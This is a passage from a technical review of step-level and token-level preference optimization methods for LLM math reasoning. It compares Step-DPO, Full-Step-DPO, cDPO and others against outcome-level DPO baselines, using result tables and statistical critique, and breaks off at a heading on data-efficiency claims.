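| correct continuation to the answer | first wrong step only | 78.47 | 37.68 |

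Contrasting only a single step, as Step-DPO does, beats outcome-level pairs by 0.91 points on GSM8K (12 of 1,319 problems) and 0.84 points on MATH (42 of 5,000). If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the problems, these leads are 1.0 and 1.9 standard errors. The MATH lead is close to the 0.8 points that Lai and colleagues found for their 7B model.

The best design leads outcome-level pairs by 3.64 points on GSM8K and 2.76 on MATH, so the one-step contrast accounts for between a quarter and a third of its advantage. The rest depends on where each output ends. Extending the chosen side of the one-step pair to the final answer adds 2.73 and 1.92 points. Starting instead from pairs in which both sides continue to the final answer, cutting the rejected side after the wrong step adds 2.58 and 0.86 points. Hwang and colleagues did not test one correct step against a whole wrong continuation,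 so it is unclear whether the two changes help independently.

A chosen continuation that runs to the answer may help because it teaches the model the rest of a working solution, much as fine-tuning would. Cutting the rejected side may help because it avoids penalizing steps that could be sound apart from the number they start with. In the pen problem, steps 4 and 5 subtract and multiply correctly, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that penalizing such steps could make the model less coherent. Together, the changes leave much more text to make more likely than to make less likely. If this imbalance produces the gain, an outcome-level method that puts extra weight on the chosen solution should recover part of it. The token-level experiments below include such a method.

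Hwang and colleagues trained for three epochs, searched three learning rates and reported the best result, and their main text mentions no separate validation set. The best of up to nine test scores tends to be higher than a typical one. This inflates every design's score, but by different amounts, so a lead of under one point is hard to interpret. They also mention no search over $\beta$, although the designs' outputs range from one step to a whole solution. The best design's lead over outcome-level pairs is more secure, because it also appeared on two other models, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B, and with two other preference losses. The two intermediate designs have scores only for DeepSeekMath.

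### How exactly the contrast must hit the error

Four rollouts locate an error only roughly. If the model would succeed from a step 30% of the time, all four rollouts fail with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%. Some of the "first wrong steps" must therefore be correct steps from which the model often fails to reach the right answer.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Mistral-7B on pairs built with 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per step. More rollouts make it harder for a step to count as wrong, and on MATH the average position of the marked step moved from 1.86 to 3.13. Accuracy hardly changed, at 17.5%, 17.4%, 17.4% and 17.1% on MATH and between 69.9% and 71.0% on GSM8K, with no upward trend.

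Moving the contrast by more than a whole step therefore brought no benefit and did little harm. Since the marked step's average position was 1.86, it was often the first step, and those pairs had no earlier correct steps to protect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that step-level pairs work mainly because they avoid penalizing the correct steps before the error. Hwang and colleagues suggest instead that a step from which the model rarely recovers may be worth avoiding even if it is technically correct. However, Mistral-7B solved fewer than one in five MATH problems, and precise locations could matter more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

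### Who writes the chosen text

Step-level pipelines often have the model write its own correct steps. Lai and colleagues recommend this because switching to GPT-4's corrections cut their 7B model's gain on MATH from 1.0 points to 0.3. The 0.7-point difference is 35 problems out of 5,000, or 1.6 standard errors if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the problems.

Hwang and colleagues found the opposite order on GSM8K. They trained Mistral-7B on 5,800 pairs and changed the model that supplied the continuations:

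| Source of the pairs | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| none (before preference training) | 63.68 |
| outcome-level pairs | 66.64 |
| step-level, continuations by DeepSeekMath | 66.79 |
| step-level, continuations by an earlier version of Mistral | 67.70 |
| step-level, continuations by the base model itself | 68.46 |
| step-level, located and corrected by GPT-4 | 69.14 |

GPT-4's lead over the base model is 9 problems, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment also favored GPT-4, because GPT-4 located the wrong steps itself and the 5,800 pairs included only problems it had answered correctly. The prompt asked GPT-4 to keep the style of the preceding steps, which may have made its corrections easier for Mistral to learn from than ordinary GPT-4 corrections.

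DeepSeekMath's result is better evidence for preferring self-written text. DeepSeekMath was the stronger solver, at 71.4% against Mistral's 63.7%, but its continuations led to a score 1.7 points lower than Mistral's own continuations did. However, this comparison also changed how errors were located, because it used DeepSeekMath's rollouts to find them, and a stronger solver can recover from steps at which Mistral would fail.

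Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on one correct solution per problem. Accuracy was more than one point higher when a fine-tuned version of the same model had written the solutions than when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had. The pretrained model assigned the self-written solutions a higher probability, so Setlur and colleagues argue that it could learn from them with less memorization.

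Self-written steps are a reasonable default, but the evidence does not rule out that steps written by a stronger model could help. Changing the writer can shift accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, about as much as the one-step contrast does. When comparing kinds of pair, the size of this shift matters more than its direction, because an experiment that uses self-written text in only one arm cannot separate the two effects.

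### Weighting every step

Instead of choosing one step, Full-Step-DPO trains on all of them with unequal weights. Xu and colleagues start from the gradient of the DPO loss and split it by step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of step $i$, given the problem and the steps before it. The weighted gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^w g_i^w-\sum_i\alpha_i^l g_i^l\Big)\Big]$$

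$w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected solutions, and $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio of a whole solution. The weights $\alpha_i$, introduced earlier, are proportional to $e^{\gamma r_i}$ in the chosen solution and to $e^{-\gamma r_i}$ in the rejected one, where $r_i$ is the process reward model's score.

The temperature $\gamma$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weight on each step. As $\gamma$ goes to 0, the method becomes ordinary DPO up to scaling, except that each step of a longer solution counts for less than each step of a shorter one. As $\gamma$ grows, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring step of the chosen solution and the lowest-scoring step of the rejected one. The method then compares two single steps, as Step-DPO does, but the steps need not follow the same beginning.

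Xu and colleagues trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B with several values of $\gamma$ and found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate value. Their main runs used $\gamma=0.5$. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest step weight in a solution is then at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the smallest. These runs therefore weight all steps almost evenly, which is much closer to ordinary DPO than to a one-step contrast.

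Full-Step-DPO trained its reward model by labeling every step of a right solution 1 and every step of a wrong solution 0, with no rollouts and no human or GPT-4 labels. A model that fits such labels learns to predict how likely a solution is to end correctly, given the steps so far. In the pen problem, it would score steps 4 and 5 about as low as step 3, because all three lead to the wrong answer of 28 dollars. Full-Step-DPO therefore penalizes every step from the error onward, and all its information about steps comes from final answers. This fits the argument that many outcome labels together contain information about individual steps.

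Full-Step-DPO scored higher than Step-DPO on all four base models. On MATH, it led by 0.3 points on DeepSeekMath, 0.5 on Qwen2-7B, 1.6 on MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 3.2 on Llama-3-8B. For the first two models, Xu and colleagues evaluated the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues had released. For the other two, they ran Step-DPO themselves on the released dataset. Lai and colleagues had not worked with either model, so the chosen steps presumably came from other models. The larger leads on these two models may therefore reflect Step-DPO's training on unfamiliar text as well as the new loss.

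### What per-step pairs optimize in theory

A score for how promising a solution looks does not identify the step that made it better or worse. Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for this, the advantage, which measures how much a single action changes the expected result. Setlur and colleagues apply it to reasoning steps. Let $Q(s_{\le i})$ be the probability of reaching the right answer if a given model completes the solution after step $i$. The advantage of step $i$ is then

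$$A(s_i)=Q(s_{\le i})-Q(s_{<i})$$

Suppose that in the pen problem the model succeeds 70% of the time after step 2, 95% of the time after a correct step 3 and 5% of the time after the faulty one. The correct step has an advantage of 0.25 and the faulty step has an advantage of −0.65. If the success rate stays at 5% after step 4, that step has an advantage of zero, so only the faulty step 3 has a negative advantage. Yu and colleagues used the same difference in success rate to find their critical steps.

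Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a certain distribution of step-level pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. The pairs must come about as follows:

1. The base model writes the beginning of a solution, which both sides share.
2. The base model also writes the rejected next step $s^-$.
3. The chosen next step $s^+$ comes from a distribution that follows $\sigma(A(s^+)-A(s^-))$, which favors steps with a higher advantage than the rejected one.

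The equivalent objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\Big[\sum_i e^{A(s_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})\Big]$$

The model learns to imitate its own earlier solutions, giving more weight to steps that improved the chance of success. After any partial solution, the best policy chooses the next step $s$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(s)\,e^{A(s)/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of the correct step 3 over the faulty one rise by a factor of $e^{0.9/0.5}$, or about six.

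The theorem formalizes the idea that step-level pairs assign credit to individual steps. It doesn't compare step-level pairs with outcome-level pairs, and it describes the optimum of the objective, not the accuracy a model reaches after training on a few thousand pairs.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem's conditions. For each problem, Setlur and colleagues sample eight wrong solutions and estimate $Q$ after each step from rollouts. They cut each solution after the first step with the lowest $Q$ and pair this fragment with a complete correct solution. They do not calculate advantages or use them to draw the chosen step. As written, the algorithm also starts both outputs from the problem rather than from a shared partial solution. Training therefore penalizes the correct steps before the error, as outcome-level DPO does, and excludes only the steps after it.

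As they added training problems, standard DPO failed to improve on the fine-tuned model, even after they tuned $\beta$, while the per-step version kept improving. (A later section examines the resulting claim of an eightfold gain in data efficiency.) If the pairs were as the algorithm describes them, the improvement cannot come from not penalizing a correct beginning. It is more likely to come from cutting off the end of the rejected solution, which also helped in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

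Errors in the estimates of $Q$ can also harm training. If a useless step often appears in successful solutions to the training problems, rollouts overestimate its advantage and training makes it more common. To reduce the variance, Setlur and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds. They also added pairs that reject low-$Q$ steps from correct solutions, which brings the training data closer to the theorem's setting. This lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size they tested.

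They met the theorem's conditions exactly only on a toy problem, in which a model has to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one arm. The first node is hard to predict, but the model can copy the rest from the input. Per-step DPO sharply reduced the test error when training began from an under-trained or early-stopped model, but it did not help a model that had already memorized the training examples. They compared per-step DPO with further fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how outcome-level pairs would have done.

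### Selecting which steps to train on

If advantages identify the steps that matter, training on those alone might be enough. In *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Min and colleagues tested this with a method called ISLA. They collected 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could not solve and used DeepSeek-V3 to divide the reference solutions into steps. At every step, they used the reference text as the chosen output and Qwen's attempt at that step as the rejected one. They describe no check that Qwen's step was wrong, so some pairs may contrast two correct steps in different words.

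They then ranked the steps by the product of two quantities:

$$\text{score}(s_i)=\big[\text{acc}(x,s_{\le i})-\text{acc}(x,s_{<i})\big]\times\big[-\overline{\log p}(s_i)\big]$$

The first factor is how much the model's accuracy rises when it receives the reference step. It has the same form as the advantage, and Zhao and colleagues use it to approximate information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the final answer. The second factor is the step's average negative log-probability per token, which is high when the model is unlikely to generate the step. They limit this factor so that garbled steps with extreme values do not dominate the ranking. A step scores high if it is both useful and hard for the model to predict.

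The table gives average accuracy on six test sets, including GSM8K and MATH500, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The selected token sets contain 20% of the chosen tokens for the smallest model and 12% for the other two.

| Training pairs | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome-level | 33.0 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| every step | 38.4 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| random steps | 37.7 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| steps with the highest uncertainty | 36.6 | 44.8 | 52.9 |
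| steps with the largest rise in accuracy | 38.8 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| steps with the highest combined score | 39.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 |

The first two rows help separate the effect of training on every step from the effect of who wrote the chosen text, because both arms take that text from the same reference solutions. Training on every step beats outcome-level training by 1.0 point at 3B and 1.2 at 7B. The gap is 5.4 points at 1.5B, but that model scored only 3.2% on GSM8K before training, compared with 72.9% for the 3B model. It had probably not been giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read, and much of its gain may come from learning to do so.

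Selecting steps beats choosing them at random by 1.5 to 3.5 points and using every step by 0.6 to 1.3 points. At 7B, the lead over using every step comes mainly from Minerva Math, a small set of 272 undergraduate problems, where the selected steps lead by 6.0 points, or about 16 problems. On the other five sets they lead by 0.4 points on average, though they trail by 0.4 on MATH500. Zhao and colleagues write that even random selection improves on the full set of steps, but in their results it scores lower than the full set at all three model sizes. Good selection seems to preserve most of the benefit of step-level training with less text, but not to add much to it.

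Of the two factors, the rise in accuracy is more useful than uncertainty. Used alone, it gave better results at every model size, and at 1.5B, training on the most uncertain steps did worse than training on random ones. A step can have high uncertainty because it is badly written or irrelevant, and training on such steps helps little.

### Narrowing the contrast to tokens

Token-level methods take the same idea further, mostly by penalizing some tokens of the rejected solution less than others. Lin and colleagues call theirs cDPO. It replaces the rejected solution's log ratio with a weighted sum,

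$$\sum_t(1-s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $s_t$ is the token score introduced earlier. Tokens typical of wrong solutions have a low $s_t$ and keep almost their full penalty. The chosen solution keeps its full weight throughout, so cDPO is lopsided in the same direction as the best design of Hwang and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues first checked that a single token can determine whether a solution is correct. They forced the model to write something else in place of the critical token and let it continue. It then reached the right answer about 30% of the time. No sampled continuation succeeded after the original token, because that is how a critical token is defined.

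Their training experiments used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeekMath-7B. These are the averages over the three models:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO from the pretrained model | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

From the same starting point, cDPO scores 6.7 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 4.0 points higher on MATH500. RPO uses ordinary outcome-level pairs and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen solution. That term alone recovers 4.9 of the 6.7 points and 2.9 of the 4.0, almost three quarters of cDPO's lead on each test set. Most of cDPO's gain over DPO is therefore available without its search for the right tokens.

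cDPO's remaining lead over RPO varies across the three models, at 0.4, 1.1 and 4.0 points on GSM8K and 6, 9 and 1 problems on MATH500. Lin and colleagues mark every cDPO score as significant at $p<0.005$, but a lead of one problem cannot reach that level, so the test must compare cDPO with a weaker baseline. They also trained cDPO with twice the learning rate of the other methods, to make up for weights below 1. Those weights apply only to the rejected solutions, so the higher rate also trained the models more strongly toward the chosen ones.

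Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, compared cDPO with DPO on four models after training on GSM8K alone, again with a doubled learning rate for cDPO. On MATH500, cDPO scored 1.2 points lower on two models and 1.4 and 3.0 points higher on the others. On GSM8K, it led on all four, but no whole number of right answers out of 1,319 gives two of its scores, 67.90% and 72.90%. Both match the rounded figures that Lin and colleagues reported for the same models, so Oi and colleagues probably copied them. On the other two models, cDPO led on GSM8K by 0.2 and 4.0 points.

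Their own method, ADPO, makes no attempt to find errors. It cuts both solutions into the same number of pieces and compares them in order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_i(y_w)-h_i(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the log ratio of piece $i$, and with a single piece the loss is ordinary DPO. With 256 pieces, ADPO beat DPO by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and by 1.4 to 3.0 points on MATH500, or 7 to 15 of the 500 problems. Splitting each solution into two halves made little difference.

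These gains are hard to explain as the result of locating mistakes, since the tenth piece of a right solution may be unrelated to the tenth piece of a wrong one. The logistic function suggests another explanation. In DPO, one factor scales the gradient of the entire pair, and it shrinks as the gap between the two solutions grows. In ADPO, each piece has its own factor, which stays near one half because the gap for a single piece is small, so training can continue for longer. A smaller $\beta$ could have a similar effect in ordinary DPO, without changing the pairs or the form of the loss.

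The more recent *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely and compares it with the gradient for the chosen text. If the two point the same way, penalizing the token would also make the chosen text less likely, so the token gets a low weight. In the pen problem, this should give low weights to most of steps 1 and 2. All the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens the penalty on every rejected token. Such work should include a control run that halves the penalty on all rejected tokens equally, to test whether a weaker penalty alone produces the gain.

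GAW-PO, the finer method, improved on DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 test sets. The test sets cover coding, general reasoning and factual questions as well as mathematics, and the preference pairs came from a general assistant dataset, so the figure is only indirect evidence about mathematics. When Dutulescu and colleagues lowered $\beta$, DPO got much worse while GAW-PO kept improving, so GAW-PO's measured advantage depends on the $\beta$ used in the comparison.

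## Checking the strength of the outcome-level baseline

A step-level method can win a comparison because the outcome-level run went wrong. The clearest example is Xu and colleagues' Full-Step-DPO experiments, which used ordinary DPO and Step-DPO as baselines on four models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | MATH, before | MATH, DPO | MATH, Step-DPO | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Step-DPO |
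|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 |

DPO lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 33.9 points on MATH (the paper misprints this as 23.9) and by 61.0 points on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues had trained the same fine-tuned model with DPO, and its MATH score rose from 54.8% to 55.0%.

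On MATH, Step-DPO leads DPO by 1.2 to 34.9 points, with an average of 12. But it improves on the models before preference training by only half a point on average. Most of its lead therefore comes from DPO making the other models worse. On DeepSeekMath, the only model that DPO did not make worse, Step-DPO leads DPO by 1.2 points on MATH and trails it by 0.7 on GSM8K.

### Why the same model improved in one experiment and collapsed in the other

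Neither team lists separate settings for its outcome-level arm. If each reused the settings of its own method, the two DPO runs on Qwen2-7B compare as follows:

| Setting | Lai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5,000 | up to 16 for each problem in a 10,000-pair dataset |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 8 | 1 |
| Updates | about 310 | up to 2,500 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
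| $\beta$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Both runs use the same learning rate, but the second has a much smaller $\beta$ and may have had eight times as many updates. A smaller $\beta$ lets training push the two solutions in a pair further apart, because the pair's weight in the gradient doesn't fall to 2% until the gap between the solutions' log ratios reaches 80, compared with 10 at the larger $\beta$.

These settings cannot be the full explanation, because Full-Step-DPO used them too and reached 55.4% on MATH from the same base model. Full-Step-DPO weights the steps of a solution almost evenly, so picking out better steps is unlikely to have raised accuracy from 20% to 55%. The difference may instead arise because the weights in each solution add up to 1, which stops long solutions from dominating the gradient. The DPO run may also have used different pairs or settings. Running Full-Step-DPO on Qwen2-7B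 with $\gamma = 0$ would help show whether the scaling is responsible, since it keeps the scaling but gives every step the same weight. Xu and colleagues report varying $\gamma$ only on MetaMath-Mistral-7B.

They also show no solutions from the collapsed model. The model may have stopped reasoning correctly, or it may only have stopped writing answers in a form the scoring program could read.

### Re-evaluating Step-DPO

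In the same table, Xu and colleagues check Step-DPO by running the official evaluation script on the versions of DeepSeekMath and Qwen2-7B that Lai and colleagues had released. They found the same gains on MATH as Lai and colleagues, 1.2 points for DeepSeekMath and 1.0 for Qwen2-7B, but the scores both before and after Step-DPO were about a point lower than the published ones. Xu and colleagues write that other researchers had noticed similar issues, and they refer to a report in the Step-DPO code repository.

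Scores before and after training should come from the same evaluation, because a one-point difference between two evaluations is as large as the gain from Step-DPO. Combining Qwen2-7B's score before training from the Step-DPO paper (54.8%) with its score after Step-DPO from the re-evaluation (54.9%) would shrink the gain to 0.1 points. Swapping the sources would nearly double the gain, to 1.9 points.

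For the other two models, Xu and colleagues ran Step-DPO themselves with the public code and data. On MATH, MetaMath-Mistral-7B gained 0.7 points and Llama-3-8B lost 0.8. If each model's results before and after training differ on 10% of the problems, both changes are less than two standard errors. Both models did better on GSM8K, gaining 1.9 and 1.6 points. So the published gains on MATH hold up for the released models, but training two other models on the same data did not clearly reproduce them.

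### How DPO can make right solutions less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both solutions become less likely. Suppose a right and a wrong solution each start with a log-probability of −50. If training moves them to −70 and −110, the gap grows by 40 and the loss falls. The right solution is now $e^{20}$ (almost 500 million) times less likely. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either solution.

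The probabilities of the two solutions tend to fall together because the solutions have so much in common. In the pen problem, both include the steps showing that the shop has 48 pens at first and 30 after Monday. When training makes the wrong solution less likely, it can also make similar text less likely, including parts of the right one.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that, after 200 updates in the third round of training with a variant of DPO, the average log-probability was −166 for chosen solutions and −350 for rejected ones. With an extra loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen solution, the averages were −126 and −222. Without the term, the gap was almost twice as wide, but the chosen solutions were less likely. The width of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well a model solves problems, which further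 weakens the evidence that Lai and colleagues drew from reward margins.

DPO can also fail because of the optimizer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, report that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly. They used Adam, a standard optimizer that divides a running average $m$ of the gradient by a measure of its recent size:

$$\Delta\theta \propto -\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

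Here $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. When the model already separates most pairs, the gradient is close to zero. If $\epsilon$ is even smaller than the gradient, the division scales the gradient back up, and the updates stay nearly full size even though their direction is mostly noise. A larger $\epsilon$ made these collapses rarer. Lanchantin and colleagues offer this mechanism only as a possible explanation. It would fit a long run on fixed pairs, such as the one that ruined Qwen2-7B, but Xu and colleagues do not report their value of $\epsilon$.

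### Adding a likelihood term

The best-documented repair adds the kind of term just described. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. A falling probability for the chosen solution now adds to the loss, even if the gap keeps widening.

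They started from Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat and sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 20 to each MATH problem. They then paired right solutions with wrong ones, which produced 55,000 to 75,000 examples per round. In the table, the two DPO runs without the term use the same pairs as the first round with it.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
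| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, three rounds | 81.1 | 20.8 |

With the same pairs and labels, the term raised accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, several times the usual step-level lead of one or two points. Without the term, DPO reversed part of the gain from fine-tuning, lowering accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH.

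On MATH, however, most of the first round's improvement comes from imitating the chosen solutions. Fine-tuning on them alone gives 4.3 of the 5.2 points that the round adds to the original model. The rejected solutions matter much more on GSM8K, where the full loss beats this fine-tuning by 7.9 points.

Pang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and, on GSM8K, used 1,000 held-out training problems to choose how long to train. They do not say whether they tuned plain DPO separately, so its settings may explain some of its deficit. A fall in the chosen solutions' probability does not explain every bad result either. That probability fell on GSM8K, where plain DPO still improved the original model, and rose slightly on MATH, where plain DPO did not help.

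Pang and colleagues also cite a related fix, DPO-Positive, by Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024). It adds a penalty only when the chosen solution becomes less likely than under the reference model, whereas the likelihood term pushes the solution's probability up even when it has not fallen.

### Replacing the pairs during training

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it uses pairs collected before training. As the model changes, the mistakes in those pairs become less typical of its current output. The remedy is to build new pairs from solutions sampled from the current model.

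Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the model that writes the solutions has to be refreshed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics collection, and paired a random right solution with a random wrong one. The "semi-online" runs refreshed the solution-writing model after every 100 or every 10 training updates, and the online run refreshed it after every update. The researchers also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Like the paired training, GRPO used only final answers as labels.

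| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Refreshing the preference pairs every 100 updates added 5.2 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the 1,980 NuminaMath problems compared with offline DPO. More frequent refreshing added little or nothing further, and GRPO did no better than DPO with refreshed pairs. Every score averages 50 answers per problem, which removes most of the noise from sampling. This averaging does not account for variation between training runs, and all runs started from the same model.

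The likelihood term did not help in this experiment. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen solutions had not lost much probability, so the term had little to correct. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one, instead of picking one pair at random, made no real difference. With a fixed reference model, online DPO could make solutions very short and less accurate. Updating the reference model during training reduced this risk.

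Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* that plain DPO can be a strong baseline. They had Qwen2.5-7B generate eight solutions to each MATH training problem, then trained it for one round on pairs labeled by final answers. Its score rose from 64.2% to 74.2% on MATH500 and from 86.4% to 89.8% on GSM8K. The share of MATH500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%, so training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from the same procedure, so a good DPO result on one model is weak evidence that DPO will work well on another.

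They also tried selecting whole solutions with a process reward model, choosing the one whose worst step scored highest and rejecting the one whose worst step scored lowest. Qwen2.5-7B then reached 74.6% on MATH500, only two problems more than with final answers alone. A version that also rejected wrong solutions with high step scores reached 75.8%, eight problems more than with final answers alone. Step scores therefore added little when they were used only to choose which whole solutions to pair.

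To compare DPO with reinforcement learning, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DPO for six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems, again with final answers as the only labels. The model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks. Two models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 48.8% and 47.7%. The DPO training needed a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the higher-scoring reinforcement learning run took a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

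Outcome-level training also needs its own tuning. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) describes a baseline tuned this way, with new pairs in each round and a search over five learning rates on a Mistral model. The chosen rate was 1 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the rate in both Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO. The selected checkpoint came after the first round for GSM8K and after the fourth for MATH. Someone who reuses a step-level method's learning rate and training length for the outcome-level baseline could miss these settings.

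### Step-level methods against repaired baselines

Lai et al., Lu et al. and Xu et al. all compared their methods with plain DPO. Their results show that step-level training can beat the simplest outcome-level method, but not how it would compare with an outcome-level method that corrects plain DPO's flaws.

In the SVPO experiments, the step-level loss includes an imitation term that has much the same effect as the likelihood term. The outcome-level loss may have had no such term. If so, the two arms' scores could differ by several points even if the kind of pair made no difference.

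Two of the experiments described earlier did include a likelihood term in the outcome-level arm. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the lead of critical-step pairs on MATH500 was about a third smaller with ORPO, which has such a term in its loss, than with DPO. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the outcome-level method RPO closed almost three quarters of the gap between plain DPO and their token-level method.

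Step-level pairs kept some of their lead in both cases. If the other step-level gains shrank as much, many would be too small to distinguish from chance. Step-level training might also benefit from fresh pairs, so a fair test would give both methods the likelihood term and several rounds of new pairs.

### Whether the final answers are what the model learns from

Outcome-level pairs are supposed to work because the chosen solution is right and the rejected one is wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* by varying whether the chosen and rejected solutions were right. They used Nemotron-4B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, to generate solutions to 3,500 problems, then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on them with DPO. One run used the standard pairs, with a right solution chosen over a wrong one. In the other runs, both solutions were right, both were wrong,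 or a wrong solution was chosen over a right one.

All four runs improved the model, even when training favored wrong solutions over right ones. Its average score over seven sets of math problems rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual pairs did best and the wrong-to-wrong pairs did worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer.

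The reversed pairs make this conclusion hard to accept. If right solutions usually contain better reasoning, then preferring wrong ones should teach the model to reason worse. Training in both directions helped, so the cause probably has little to do with which solution was better. It could be the style or length of the solutions, or the fact that Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, while the original model had only one score. The average also gives every test set equal weight, so a rise of 0.8 points could come from 15 more right answers on the 272 problems of Minerva Math, with no change elsewhere.

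Another of their experiments is better evidence that whole solutions contain useful information about reasoning. They took the chosen solutions from a 32B model and the rejected ones from a 3B model of the same family, without checking any final answers. A separate language model rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in one of these ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500 pairs. On the harder math problems, accuracy rose from about 56% to 60%. The rating for how well the steps follow from each other was the most reliable of the five for picking useful pairs.

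Final answers may matter even here. The 32B model solves 93% of MATH500 and the 3B model 61%, so the chosen solutions were probably right far more often than the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues also do not report results for random subsets of 5,000 pairs, which might have done as well as the selected ones. Whole-solution pairs probably teach more than which answer is right, but how much more is unclear. Reversing or shuffling the labels in both arms of a comparison between step-level and outcome-level pairs would show how much of each gain depends on the labels.

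## Judging the data-efficiency claims

Some researchers claim that their method gets better results from the same data, or needs less of it. What such a claim means depends on what they count and which method they compare theirs with.

| Claim | What the researchers count | What they compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues: eight times the efficiency | synthetic problems, each with one GPT-4 or Gemini solution | supervised fine-tuning on those solutions |
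| Lai and colleagues: nearly 3 points from 10,000 pairs | step-level pairs and training updates | the same model before preference training |
| Lee and colleagues: 5,000 pairs match 16,500 | whole-solution pairs used in training | training on all 16,500 pairs |

The first two claims concern step-level training, but neither figure compares it with outcome-level pairs.

### The eight-fold figure

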